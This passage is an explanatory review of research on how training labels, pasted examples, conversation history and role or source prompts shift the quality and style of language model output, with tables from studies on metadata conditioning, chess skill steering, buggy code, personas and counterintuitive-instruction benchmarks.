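With γ at 1, the label has its ordinary effect. Fan and colleagues set γ to 1.5, so a label that would ordinarily raise a token's logit from 2 to 3 would raise it to 3.5. The quality label was "Quality Score: 5", the highest score a label could give. GPT-4o then rated the continuations from 1 to 10 for coherence, correctness, reasonableness and relevance.

| Label | Prompts | Training | No label | Label | Amplified |
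|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality score | Health | With labels | 8.20 | 8.20 | 8.69 |
| Quality score | Health | Ordinary | 8.37 | 8.22 | 8.09 |
| Quality score | History | With labels | 5.36 | 5.67 | 6.45 |
| Quality score | History | Ordinary | 5.52 | 5.68 | 7.04 |
| Topic and format | Health | With labels | 8.01 | 8.26 | 9.07 |
| Topic and format | Health | Ordinary | 7.75 | 7.79 | 7.66 |
| Topic and format | History | With labels | 5.35 | 5.23 | 7.15 |
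| Topic and format | History | Ordinary | 5.19 | 5.95 | 6.04 |

These ratings are noisy. The ordinary model without a label should score the same whichever label is being tested, but on the health prompts it scored 8.37 in one comparison and 7.75 in the other. Differences of half a point therefore mean little, and without amplification no label clearly affected the labelled models.

With amplification, the topic and format labels worked well, but the quality score did not. On the history prompts, the score helped the ordinary model, which was trained without such scores, more than the model trained with them. The most likely explanation is that the words "Quality Score: 5" already have some effect on any model trained on web text.

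The good token worked much better for Korbak and colleagues because their labels applied to single sentences, their training text included plenty of bad sentences, and the same scorers supplied both the labels and the grades. The score from 0 to 5, by contrast, measured how educational a whole page was, and the judge graded a different quality.

Amplifying a label can also change the facts in the output as well as the style. Fan and colleagues gave a model the label for a personal blog on fashion and beauty and had it complete a sentence about why Julius Caesar was assassinated. At γ = 2 the reason given was "his taste in makeup", and at γ = 4 it was too much jewellery. With γ above 1, the output also no longer follows the model's estimate of how such a blog would continue, so it can be more stereotypical than any real fashion blog.

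Made-up web addresses can also steer a model. The researchers who had trained models with domain labels invented an address for each benchmark that suggested its task, such as a fact quiz or a test of social skills. Starting the prompt with these addresses raised the labelled model's average score from 56.7 to 57.2, but hardly changed an ordinary model's (55.7 to 55.8). Since the addresses were new, the labelled model must have used the familiar words in them. If the training labels had been hashed strings, a user couldn't have invented a useful new one.

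### Bad labels

Korbak and colleagues report no text generated after the bad label, so their results don't fully test whether a model writes at the level its label calls for. The closest earlier result is from Keskar and colleagues, whose model wrote a complaint when given a one-star rating, but the rating changed the reviewer's opinion, not the quality of the writing.

The toxicity threshold suggests that text after the bad token would be less offensive than the token's name implies. Suppose the ordinary model's average toxicity of 0.0141 roughly matches that of the training text. Sentences with the bad token would then average about 0.028 if they made up half of the sentences, or about 0.14 if they made up only a tenth. In both cases most of them would be harmless, so a model that imitated them faithfully would mostly write harmless sentences.

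In the web-address study, the closest thing to a bad label is the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive content. The researchers put either this address or that of Fact Monster, a trivia site, before questions from four benchmarks, without worked examples, and compared the results.

| Benchmark | 4chan | No address | Fact Monster |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 66.7 | 69.6 | 70.7 |
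| ARC-Challenge | 41.1 | 43.2 | 45.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 53.6 | 54.7 | 60.9 |
| OpenBookQA | 47.8 | 48.4 | 52.4 |

The 4chan address lowered every score, but only by 0.6 to 2.9 points. With 1,000 questions per benchmark, chance can move a score by a point or two. The trivia address made a larger difference on three of the four benchmarks. A model that fully imitated 4chan would presumably have done much worse, but the questions look nothing like message board posts, and the training corpus was a selection of better web pages that may have contained little from 4chan. The test measured only whether the model preferred the right answer, not how it would have written.

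In the same study, the researchers had both models write freely after Wikipedia's address and measured toxicity with the scorer that Korbak and colleagues used. Toxicity fell in both models, and fell further in the one trained with addresses. The researchers don't report the same test with 4chan's address.

### Prompts without a label

Training on labelled text can make a model worse at handling short prompts that have no label. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* shows how large this effect can be, using 32 artificial grammars, each the result of five choices between two sets of rules. The labels revealed none, one, three or all five of these choices, and half of the training sentences had no label. Small 12-layer models then completed sentences without any labels. The table gives the share of grammatical completions by the number of tokens in the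 prompt.

| Choices revealed in training | 5 tokens | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| One | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Three | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Five | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

Given a prompt of five tokens, the models trained with detailed labels failed almost completely. Given 25 tokens, they did at least as well as the model trained without labels. The proposed explanation is that a label tells the model which grammar the text follows, so the model gets less practice at working that out from the text. In terms of the mixture formula, labels make the model better at predicting text within each type but worse at inferring the type from the prompt. When the prompt is long enough to make the type obvious, the weaker inference no longer matters and the model still benefits from the better prediction.

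This probably explains why Fan and colleagues found a gain from web addresses when the prompt included five worked examples, but almost none without examples (46.9 against 46.7). It also explains why the earlier web-address recipe ends with plain text. A model trained only on labelled documents averaged 50.3 without a label, compared with 55.7 for a model trained the ordinary way.

Labels are most useful when they are present both in training and in use. In the grammar study, models predicted text much better if they had a label at test time. *MAPLE* (2026) found the same with real text labelled by region, using models of up to 3 billion parameters. For every continent, the models that had labels in both training and testing made the best predictions. A single model could thus keep several regional varieties apart. A user wants roughly the same separation when she asks for an engineer's review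 and not a careless buyer's.

### What a quality score measures

A label can only steer a model towards the kind of text that scored highly. For web text, the scorer is often a classifier trained to distinguish a small set of trusted documents from ordinary web pages. A document's score is the classifier's estimate of the probability that it belongs to the trusted set. If an ideal classifier is trained on equal numbers of both, a document that is ten times as likely to appear in the trusted set as on the web scores 10/11, or about 0.91.

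Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, examined what such scores measure. A document can score highly because it is typical of the trusted set or because it is very unlike the rest of the web. The researchers trained models with 350 million parameters on only the highest-scoring web pages. The models usually did better on a science quiz, but with strict selection they often got worse at predicting the trusted documents.

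Nait Saada and colleagues also proposed a test of real quality. If one kind of text is cleaner than another, a model trained on the clean text should predict even the dirty text better than a model trained on the dirty text does, because clean text is easier to learn from. This held for mixtures of clean and dirty documents but not for text sorted by classifier scores, which they take to reflect style and subject more than quality.

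Those experiments were about selecting text, but the same problem applies to labelling it. If the trusted set consists of friendly explanations for beginners, a "high quality" label should make the model write in that style. An engineer's kettle review with a table of boiling times might be labelled low quality.

Developers of larger models have also started to use labels, though not always for quality. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on an open model, describes training documents that begin with readable text giving their content type, language, domain and source. According to the report, the labels were added to make learning more efficient.

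*Introspective X Training* (2026) labels documents by quality at several stages of training, including instruction tuning. Each document begins either with one of five grades from "low" to "high" or with a written critique that explains the grade. The grades are ordinary words, whereas Korbak and colleagues used special tokens. Ordinary words are easier to use in a prompt, but they make the results harder to interpret because a word like "high" already had a meaning in web text. If the output improves, the cause could be the word's earlier meaning, its new association with good documents, or both.

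## Style shown by examples in the prompt

Most users can't train a model on labelled text, but they can paste examples into a prompt. If the examples are three careless kettle reviews, the model's own review will resemble them only if it can infer a style from their words. The best-known mechanism for this explains part of the resemblance.

### Copying tokens

A language model processes text in layers, and most layers contain attention heads, components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Some of these, called induction heads, copy earlier text. For example, if a pasted review contains "kettel", split into the tokens "ket" and "tel", and the new review has just reached "ket", an induction head can make "tel" more likely to come next.

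1. In an early layer, another head has stored at each position which token came just before. At "tel", it has stored "ket".
2. In a later layer, the induction head compares the current token, "ket", with these stored tokens and finds the match at "tel".
3. It raises the logit of "tel", so the new review is likely to repeat the misspelling.

In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) trace the idea to Olsson and colleagues (2022) and call these heads crucial for completing patterns.

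Copying of this kind can explain why a model repeats a product name, a misspelling or a layout from the pasted reviews, but not why a model that has read "kettel" goes on to write "recieved", which appears in none of them. An attention head that also matched similar tokens could copy more loosely, but it would still need something in the reviews to match. To make new mistakes of the right sort, the model needs some internal estimate of how careless the writer is. Such an estimate is easier to look for in chess than in prose, because people don't agree on how to score prose.

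### A chess model that estimates the players' strength

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two small models, with 25 and 50 million parameters, on 16 million chess games from the website Lichess. Each game was a string of characters listing the moves, and the models were trained only to predict the next character. The training data did not include the rules or the players' skill levels.

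The models learned to estimate players' strength anyway. Karvonen trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input, to distinguish games where White was rated below 1550 from games where White was rated above 2050. The probe was right 90.5% of the time on the larger model, compared with 69.3% on a network of the same size with random weights. Estimating strength helps a model predict moves, since weak players make different moves from strong ones.

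Karvonen then had the models play 5,000 games against the weakest level of Stockfish, a chess program, in each of several conditions. Some games began normally and others with 20 random moves. In some conditions, he also used activation steering to alter the models' estimate of skill, by adding or subtracting a "skill vector" (the average activations in 2,000 high-skill games minus those in 2,000 low-skill games). The table gives the win rates in per cent, counting a draw as half a win.

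| Model | Opening | Unaltered | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers | Normal | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
| 16 layers | Random | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |
| 8 layers | Normal | 49.6 | 54.8 | 5.5 |
| 8 layers | Random | 15.7 | 31.3 | 3.6 |

After an opening of 20 random moves, the larger model won only 16.7% of the time. This may be because random moves look like the work of two terrible players, and the model predicted how such players would continue. Adding the skill vector raised its win rate to 43.2% without any retraining, so the model could handle these strange positions much better than it had been doing. The probe also supports this explanation, as it classed 99.4% of 4,000 games with random openings as low-skill. It had only two classes to choose from, so this isn't a precise estimate. The vector helped much less after normal openings, where the moves gave no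 sign of bad play.

In both models, the vector recovered about half of the performance lost to the random opening. The rest of the loss may reflect real difficulty with unfamiliar positions, or the vector may be too crude to recover it. Karvonen also reports only the best of several settings, which slightly inflates the result.

In the mixture formula, the opening changed the probability the model assigned to each type of game. Bad output alone is therefore weak evidence that a model can't do better. However, a 50-million-parameter chess model with no instruction tuning is very different from a chatbot, and chess skill is much closer to a single quantity than writing quality is.

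### Bugs in the context

Researchers can test the quality of computer code by running it. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) describes an experiment on Codex, an early OpenAI model for programming. The researchers told Codex to write correct code and included either good code or subtly buggy code in the prompt. Codex wrote more bugs after the buggy code than after the good code, so the researchers concluded that it could write better code than it did after seeing the bugs.

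They also considered whether the buggy code might have confused the model, but thought this unlikely to matter much because the bugs were common ones, such as loops that run once too often, and Codex's training data from GitHub was full of poor code. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) adds that larger versions wrote more correct code after either kind of prompt, but that the gap between the two prompts widened with size. One would expect the gap to widen if better predictors are also better at detecting that the code so far is bad, whereas confusion should probably decrease as models grow.

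Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, found a much larger effect. They took correct solutions to short programming problems, replaced one operator with its opposite (a plus with a minus, for example), cut the solutions off after that point and had models finish them. For CodeGen-2B-mono, a model with 2 billion parameters, 54.9% of completions passed all the tests with the original operator, but only 3.1% did with the altered one. The model did better with no partial solution at all (9.3%). With real mistakes from programming contests, the pass rate fell from 37.8% to 4.3%.

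This is weak evidence that models imitate bad code. When Dinh and colleagues inspected the failures, the most common kind, found in 90% of the problem instances, was that the model continued as though the operator were still correct. Suppose a function should report whether a bank balance ever drops below zero, and the altered draft subtracts deposits instead of adding them. The usual next line, which checks for a negative balance, is good code but now gives the wrong answer. The model missed the mistake, which is nearly the opposite of picking up a bad programmer's habits. One wrong operator is also only slight evidence that the programmer is bad.

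Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, took 546 real bugs from open-source Java projects and gave seven models the code that came before each faulty line. They then compared the line each model wrote with both the faulty line and its later correction. On average, 151 lines were closer to the correction and 149 were closer to the bug. Most of the rest resembled neither.

The models can't have copied the faulty line from the prompt, though, because it was never there. Much of the effect probably comes from memorization. GPT-4o reproduced the historical bug exactly 152 times, and only 32 of its other lines were closer to the bug than to the correction. Guo and colleagues didn't run any of the code either, and a faulty line often differs from its correction by only a few characters. Models that produced the right sort of line but picked the detail at random would give roughly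 a near-even split.

Those models are all old. The best evidence on current ones comes from Yu, Fan and colleagues (2026), who studied security holes instead of ordinary bugs in *A.S.E 2.0*. They removed a piece of code from a real project, asked a model to rewrite it, and then ran both the normal tests and an attack on the result. In 74 tasks, the project contained another piece of code with the same weakness. Adding one such piece to the prompt raised the share of working but vulnerable code by 6.3 percentage points, averaged over three models. Irrelevant code of the same length raised it by only 0.6 points. The prompt also contained the project's own safeguard, so the models had both a good example and a bad one.

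Models also imitate good examples. One task was to write the part of an image library that reads the dimensions of a GIF file. When the prompt included the library's code for another image format, which rejects images of zero width, GPT-5.4 wrote the same check and its code survived the attack in every run. When the prompt instead included any of four other selections of the library's code, none of which contained the check, the model's code passed the normal tests but never survived the attack.

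An increase of 6.3 points is modest, given that 40 to 50% of the code in the study's main comparison worked but was exploitable. The model may also have been reusing a specific solution rather than imitating the code's general quality. The added code handled the same kind of input and left out the same check, so a model that simply reused the nearest solution would produce this result without inferring anything about the programmer. A better test would add code with an unrelated weakness and measure whether the new code became less secure in general, which is closer to what happened with Codex.

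Yu and colleagues also studied coding agents. The agents produced exploitable code in 61.6% of the runs in which they had come across insecure code of this kind, compared with 48.4% of other runs. But the agents chose what to read in a project, so the two groups of runs may have differed in other ways.

### Wrong and conflicting examples

An influential early study found that wrong answers in a prompt's examples did very little harm, although they should do a lot if models often reuse what is in the prompt. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave models such as GPT-3 sixteen examples of a task, for instance texts labelled by sentiment. They then replaced the labels with random ones, so a glowing review might be labelled "negative". The models' performance dropped by only 0 to 5 percentage points and usually stayed well above their performance without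 examples.

Other changes lowered scores more. Replacing the example texts with random sentences from elsewhere lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most of the set-ups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points in the usual arrangement, where the models predicted the label from the text. Pairing each text with a label also mattered. The models apparently used the examples to recognise the type of text and the form of an answer, while relying on their training for the answers themselves.

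A single incorrect example can reduce a model's accuracy on tasks it can't do without examples. Jiao and colleagues tested two such tasks. In one, the model has to work out which arithmetic operation a symbol stands for from several solved sums. In the other, the examples give the meanings of invented words. When the researchers made one example follow the wrong rule, accuracy fell by 16 points on average and by as much as 58 in the worst case. Accuracy was still lower even when seven of eight examples were correct.

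When the bad example turned a right answer into a wrong one in the arithmetic task, the models were usually copying the example's operation, not just confused. The wrong answer used that operation 81% of the time for Qwen3-4B and 71% of the time for Llama-3.2-3B. The bad example's position in the list also affected the models' answers, although a careful reader would give every example the same weight.

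Probes detected signs of both rules in the early and middle layers, and a single answer emerged only in the late ones. Switching off a few attention heads improved performance by more than 10%. Some of those heads attended too much to certain positions in the list, and others, in later layers, gave the minority rule too much weight.

Some loss is expected from a pure predictor. A list in which one sum in eight is wrong suggests that about one in eight of the next sums will be wrong too, so a model that continued the list faithfully would lose about 12 points, far less than the loss of 58 points.

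These results probably differ from Min and colleagues' because of what the models had already learned in training. They had learned how people express approval, so wrong labels had little effect, but they could learn the unknown symbol's meaning only from the examples. Imitating a style can depend on both training and examples. A model trained on many careless reviews needs only a hint to write one, but it can learn a particular person's habits only from the examples. However, all four of Jiao and colleagues' models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and the tasks had rules with right answers. The study also didn't test prompts that mixed one careless review with seven good ones.

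### Which features carry over

Imitating a particular person is a harder test. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) collected texts by 400 ordinary people, including news articles, work emails, blog posts and Reddit messages. They gave each of six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, five texts by one author and a summary of a sixth, then asked it to write the sixth in that author's style. The summary specified the content so that the comparison would be about style.

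They judged the results with a program that guessed the author from a list, another that checked whether two texts had the same author, a third that compared measurable features of style, and a commercial detector of machine writing. These tools worked well on human texts. The first program's top five guesses included the true author 80 to 96% of the time, depending on the kind of text, and the detector almost never labeled a human text as machine-written.

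The models came fairly close to the writers' styles in news and email but did badly on blogs and forum posts. Their texts often fell back into a generic tone, and the detector easily recognised them as machine-written. Adding more examples helped only a little.

News articles and work emails follow conventions that thousands of writers share. A model that recognises the type of text gets the formality and stock phrases right, which already brings it close to any individual author's style. A blogger's style consists largely of habits that other bloggers don't share, and little or no training text matches it. The model would have to infer that style entirely from the five posts in the prompt. Related examples count for less, which suggests that a second or third post by the same person adds less than the first.

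The experiment may understate what models can do, because Wang and colleagues set the sampling temperature to zero. This setting would hide even a perfectly learned habit of writing "alot" one time in five, and such occasional habits are a large part of informal style. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, and all but perhaps the very best are well behind today's.

Models seem to copy format from examples more reliably than any other feature of style. Min and colleagues found that models depended on format even when they ignored whether the labels were right, and in the earlier example with alternating "Baz" and "Rud" labels, a model followed the layout of a list at the expense of its meaning. Register comes next, at least where the type of text has firm conventions, and personal quirks come last. Length probably ranks near the top, but the evidence is thinner and comes from chats,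 where the examples are replies a model wrote earlier.

### A model's own replies as examples

In the simplest set-up, a chatbot's only memory of a conversation is the transcript, which the software sends to the model, earlier replies included, with each new message. By the tenth request, the prompt contains nine examples of how the assistant answers, none of them chosen by the user. If the user asks for several kettle reviews and the first is too long and too cheerful, it becomes one of the examples for the next.

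Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, tested how removing a chatbot's earlier replies from a conversation affects later answers. They had four models, including GPT-5.2, answer users' later requests from real chatbot conversations, with either the full transcript or a version without those replies. GPT-5 judged which answer was better.

Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often gave better answers than keeping the full text. It also made the new answers about 25% shorter at the median. Huang and colleagues say this is because models with the full transcript tend to go over their earlier replies again. That would lengthen answers even if models didn't imitate the length of earlier replies, so the result is only weak evidence that they do. Removing the replies but keeping the user's messages made the answers modestly worse, and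 removing the user's earlier messages as well made them much worse.

The team also looked for replies that wrongly carried something over from an earlier one. An automatic judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, found this in 14.3% of 729 replies by GPT-5.2, and at least once in 39.3% of the 150 conversations. Most often, the model stuck to the content or style of an earlier answer after the user had asked for something different. Other problems included reused code and repeated false claims. In one conversation, the model carried a setting from one data-analysis method into the code for another, which caused a bug. Only 6 replies fell into the category for repeated reasoning habits and stylistic tics, but the judge was counting faults, so it would have missed any style that carried over without causing a problem.

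To test whether long prompts caused the errors, Huang and colleagues replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length. The error disappeared in every case they retested from the three most common categories. This is limited evidence, because an error can't carry over from a reply that has been removed, but it does suggest that length alone wasn't producing answers that looked like carry-over.

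In one of those retests, GPT-5.2 was given a transcript in which its own earlier replies appeared to be irrelevant text. It apologised for them and remarked that something had clearly gone wrong. A model that only continued the pattern would have produced more irrelevant text. This is a single anecdote, but it shows a tuned model treating bad examples as mistakes to correct. When the earlier replies are plausible and only slightly wrong, as most of the carried-over errors were, there is much less to mark them as mistakes.

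## Style described in words

Asking a language model for a kettle review "as an appliance engineer would write it", without giving it a sample to copy, can change the review's manner (its tone, vocabulary and layout). It can also change the substance, such as whether the boiling times are right, and add claims about the review's quality, such as "as an engineer with twenty years' experience". Correct boiling times require knowledge, but an expert tone and a claim to experience don't, so a review can sound much more expert without being any more accurate.

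### Expert roles

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic often advise users to give the model a role, such as maths teacher or tax expert, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert*. The evidence that this makes answers more accurate is poor. In *Prompting Science Report 4*, Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) asked models difficult academic questions after assigning them roles such as "a world-class physics expert". Expert roles did not reliably improve accuracy, and those in the wrong field sometimes lowered it. The six models tested included GPT-4o and o4-mini, according to the notes page *Basil et al 2025*.

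Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, examined the manner of models' answers as well as their accuracy. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and MT-Bench, a set of open-ended tasks whose answers another model graded from 1 to 10. The table compares no role, the average over all 12 roles in the study, and the expert role that matched the subject.

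| Model | MT-Bench: none | Average role | Matched expert | MMLU: none | Average role | Matched expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.56 | 7.61 | 7.53 | 71.7 | 66.9 | 69.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 8.74 | 7.36 | 7.16 | 59.8 | 58.4 | 58.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.23 | 7.42 | 7.46 | 68.4 | 49.1 | 46.3 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 6.51 | 6.75 | 6.73 | 53.1 | 49.5 | 50.5 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 6.78 | 6.73 | 6.73 | 52.6 | 35.1 | 34.4 |

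The matched expert's MT-Bench score was always within 0.2 points of the average role's, although the 12 roles included a critic and a safety monitor. Any effect therefore came mostly from having a role at all, rather than from the expertise it named.

On MMLU, every model did worse when given an expert role. Hu and colleagues suggest that a role makes the model focus on following instructions, so it recalls facts less well. But Llama's score on the social science questions fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, and a model that recalled none of the facts would still get about 25% by guessing among the four options. The role therefore probably also disrupted the way Llama gave its answers.

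Roles had a clearer effect on style. When asked for an email requesting feedback on a financial report, Qwen wrote two plain sentences and scored 7 out of 10. With a writing role, it added a subject line, a greeting and a numbered list, and scored 9. But a role made one answer about dice worse. Mistral-7B correctly gave the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice as 35/36, but miscounted the outcomes when given a mathematician's role. These examples are hand-picked, and the category averages are noisy. Qwen's coding score fell from 7.40 to 6.75 with the matched expert role, but the lower figure has an uncertainty of about 1.0.

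A role can also change behaviour that developers have specifically trained. When given a detailed role as a safety monitor, one model refused 70.9% of the harmful requests in a standard test, up from 53.2%. This increase is large, but a model needs no additional knowledge to refuse.

### Novice roles

Prompts that ask a model to show less knowledge work better than prompts that ask for more. Basil and colleagues found that giving a model the role of a layperson, a young child or a toddler often reduced its accuracy.

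The mixture formula can explain the asymmetry. Suppose tuning has made a good answer 49 times as likely as a poor one, so its probability is 0.98. A label that triples those odds raises the probability only to 0.993, while one that divides them by three lowers it to 0.94. But a model that simply follows the label would show the same asymmetry, because it can answer worse than its ability allows but not better.

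Lower accuracy alone doesn't show that a model is imitating a novice well, since a real toddler would get almost nothing right except by luck. *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?* (2025) says faithful imitations would be useful because pupils can learn by finding and explaining a weak classmate's mistakes. It also notes that developers usually train models to perform well, so playing a weak pupil goes against their default behaviour. Hu and colleagues cite the paper as an example of models failing to play such characters.

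Describing the user can also affect a model's answers. *Who's Asking?* (2025) tested six models on five sets of factual questions. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, describing a user with no connection to the subject lowered a model's accuracy by 55% of its original value in the worst case. Describing a user whose background fitted the question raised accuracy for almost all the models. Instruction-following doesn't explain the drop well, since the descriptions didn't request any change in the answer. The drop would make sense if the description changed the kind of text the model was continuing, though irrelevant details might also distract a model. The models tested included Claude Sonnet 3, which is now very old.

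### Naming a source

A prompt can name a source instead of a writer. In *According to*, Weller, Marone and colleagues (2023) added sentences about Wikipedia to quiz questions and measured accuracy and overlap. Overlap is the percentage of 25-character strings in the model's text that also appear in Wikipedia. The table gives results for ChatGPT in 2023 on two sets of questions, Natural Questions (NQ) and TriviaQA.

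| Added to the question | Overlap, NQ | Correct, NQ | Correct, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.8 | 32.9 | 77.8 |
| "Answer according to Wikipedia." | 34.3 | 34.8 | 78.8 |
| A request to use only what can be attributed to Wikipedia | 37.0 | 33.9 | 76.6 |
| A request to use information from Reddit | 26.5 | 31.6 | 75.8 |
| "As an expert editor for Wikipedia, I am confident in the following answer." | 33.0 | 30.2 | 73.2 |
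| A claim to have found a direct quote on Wikipedia | 33.8 | 27.6 | 70.1 |

Asking for Reddit instead of Wikipedia changed the model's wording much more than its accuracy. Compared with a prompt without the added sentence, overlap with Wikipedia fell by about a fifth, while accuracy fell by only one or two percentage points. The model gave a short answer before an explanation, and overlap was measured on the explanation, so the model could phrase the explanation differently without changing the answer.

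The last two rows contain claims about the answer's quality, written as if they were part of the answer, and both lowered accuracy. Claiming expertise lowered it by 2.7 points on NQ and 4.6 on TriviaQA, and claiming to have found a quote lowered it by more. This resembles the earlier made-up example, in which "top-quality review" led to worse reviews because the phrase was more common in poor text. But the scoring could be a simpler explanation, because it counted only answers that exactly matched the expected one. A sentence that changed the form of the answer could lower the score even if the answer was still factually correct.

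Naming a source had larger effects in other tests. Asking text-davinci-003, another OpenAI model of the time, to use only Wikipedia raised the number of correct answers by 5.3% on TriviaQA and 20.6% on NQ. On a set of tax cases, naming the US tax code raised ChatGPT's overlap with the code from 4.4 to 13.3, but its accuracy only from 52% to 55%. Quoting more doesn't guarantee a correct answer. GPT-J, an open model, was given the Wikipedia prompt and asked what only you can do according to Smokey Bear, the mascot of a campaign against forest fires. It wrongly answered "remember", with an explanation that drew more on Wikipedia than its answer without the prompt, which was also wrong.

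The effect seems to depend on instruction tuning. The request for Wikipedia roughly doubled overlap for FLAN-T5, a tuned model with 11 billion parameters, but made almost no difference to a version of the same network without instruction tuning. This suggests that the tuned model was following an instruction. But the result doesn't show that base models ignore sources. Wikipedia articles don't normally follow a request to use Wikipedia, so the request is poor evidence that one comes next. By contrast, the source and rating codes that Keskar and colleagues used steered an untuned model because they appeared in the same place in the prompt as in training.

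### Asking for flawed text

A request for bad text is a harder test of whether a model follows the prompt, because tuning has usually rewarded good text. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,012 such counterintuitive requests, half in English and half in Chinese.

The eight types of request come from reversing habits that tuning data teaches, such as answering correctly and laying out text readably. Specialists wrote the first examples, and language models then produced many more across 23 subject areas. Software filtered the examples, then experts checked each one and set the marking criteria.

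| Type | Items | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Question correction | 90 | Notice that none of the answer options is right |
| Intentional textual flaws | 86 | Include a set number of typos or other errors |
| Code without comments | 198 | Write working code with no explanatory notes |
| Counter-conventional formatting | 82 | Give long advice without lists or paragraph breaks |
| Deliberately incorrect answers | 186 | Get, say, exactly five of ten easy questions right |
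| Instructional induction | 154 | Answer a simple question that looks like a familiar harder one |
| Mid-turn instruction modification | 108 | Follow only the last of several changing requests |
| Counterfactual answering | 108 | Answer from a passage that contains a false statement |

Only two of these types, textual flaws and incorrect answers, directly require bad content. They make up about a quarter of the items, so the overall score is a poor measure of whether a model can write badly on request. The next table gives English scores for some of the models, rounded to whole numbers. "Thinking" versions write out intermediate reasoning before they answer.

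| Model | Overall | Textual flaws | Incorrect answers | Unusual format | No comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (high) | 76 | 88 | 79 | 68 | 83 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 74 | 84 | 75 | 73 | 84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71 | 78 | 86 | 57 | 76 |
| Claude Opus 4, thinking | 67 | 84 | 90 | 47 | 80 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 65 | 68 | 33 | 72 | 85 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 54 | 57 | 58 | 58 | 80 |
| GPT-4.1 | 50 | 45 | 31 | 45 | 83 |
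| Qwen3-235B, not thinking | 40 | 36 | 22 | 22 | 85 |
| Qwen3-30B, not thinking | 30 | 14 | 14 | 16 | 76 |

The best models of 2025 could usually write flawed text when asked, but weaker models usually failed. Other language models graded the text, and Zhang and colleagues report that these grades agreed with human-checked scores 98% of the time.

Failures have more than one cause. One prompt asked for three sentences containing one, two and three typos. Claude Opus 4 failed because it put four in the third sentence ("colur", "chosn", "naturaly" and "safty"). It could evidently misspell words but not keep count. Simpler requests avoid this problem. In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) ask small models to pick any wrong option, give the opposite sentiment or double the answer to a sum.

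The language of the request also affected scores. The thinking version of Qwen3-235B scored 58 for incorrect answers in English but 95 in Chinese, although the two sets of items are translations of each other.

### Why good habits get in the way

Zhang and colleagues blame the data used for supervised tuning. Annotators write correct, tidy answers, and the model learns to produce them even when a user asks for something else. With thinking turned off, Qwen3-235B ranked fifth on IFEval, a benchmark of ordinary instructions, but at least eight places lower on counterintuitive instructions, so doing well on familiar requests doesn't fully carry over to unusual ones.

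Simple imitation doesn't explain why a model would respond to a request for typos with clean prose. Misspellings and false answers are so common on the web that a model that only imitated web text should be able to write a careless kettle review easily, and probably more easily than an engineer's. The clean prose most likely comes from the tuning data.

The account still holds if it treats tuning as a change in the prior. In the earlier example, tuning cut the odds of careless text to 1 to 1,000. If the words "careless buyer" raised those odds 100-fold, the odds would still be 1 to 10, and the model would write a careless review about 9% of the time. The model would interpret the request correctly, in that the words shift its output in the right direction, but the shift would be too small to make most reviews careless.

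All the models in the table scored between 76 and 85 on leaving out comments, including those that failed at almost everything else. This may have been easy because the habit of adding comments is weaker. The training text contains plenty of code without comments, but it also contains plenty of misspelled text, so familiarity alone may not explain the scores. It probably also helped that the request requires no counting or false statements.

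The benchmark doesn't include any base models, so it can't show directly that tuning caused the failures. However, some evidence suggests that the models were able to produce the requested text. When Zhang and colleagues drew 32 answers to each request from five models and kept the best, four of the models scored close to 90 or higher. With that many attempts, some successes will be luck, but a model that couldn't produce the text at all would not have improved so much.

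Thinking usually helped as well, raising Qwen3-235B's score from 40 to 54 in English and from 43 to 71 in Chinese. The proposed explanation is that the model can plan around an unusual constraint and check a draft against it before answering. That looks more like following instructions than continuing a familiar kind of text. But thinking lowered the same model's score for noticing faulty questions in English from 35 to 6.

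Claude Opus 4 failed one of those questions even though it identified the fault in it. When asked for the weight of an empty cup, it calculated 75 grams, noted that this wasn't among the options, and chose 45 grams anyway.

### Wrong instructions to code models

Jaiswal, Divy and colleagues (2026), in *Obey, Diverge, Collapse*, report the same behaviour in programming. They gave five models 538 faulty Python programs to repair. In one condition, the prompt correctly identified the bug. In another, it confidently placed the bug in a different part of the program, with instructions for what to change there. In a third, the models had to find the bug themselves. A repair counted as successful if the program passed all its tests. The percentages below are calculated from the study's published counts.

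| Model | Correct instruction | Incorrect instruction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 96.3 | 85.3 | 11.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.1 | 60.0 | 30.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 90.0 | 65.6 | 24.3 |
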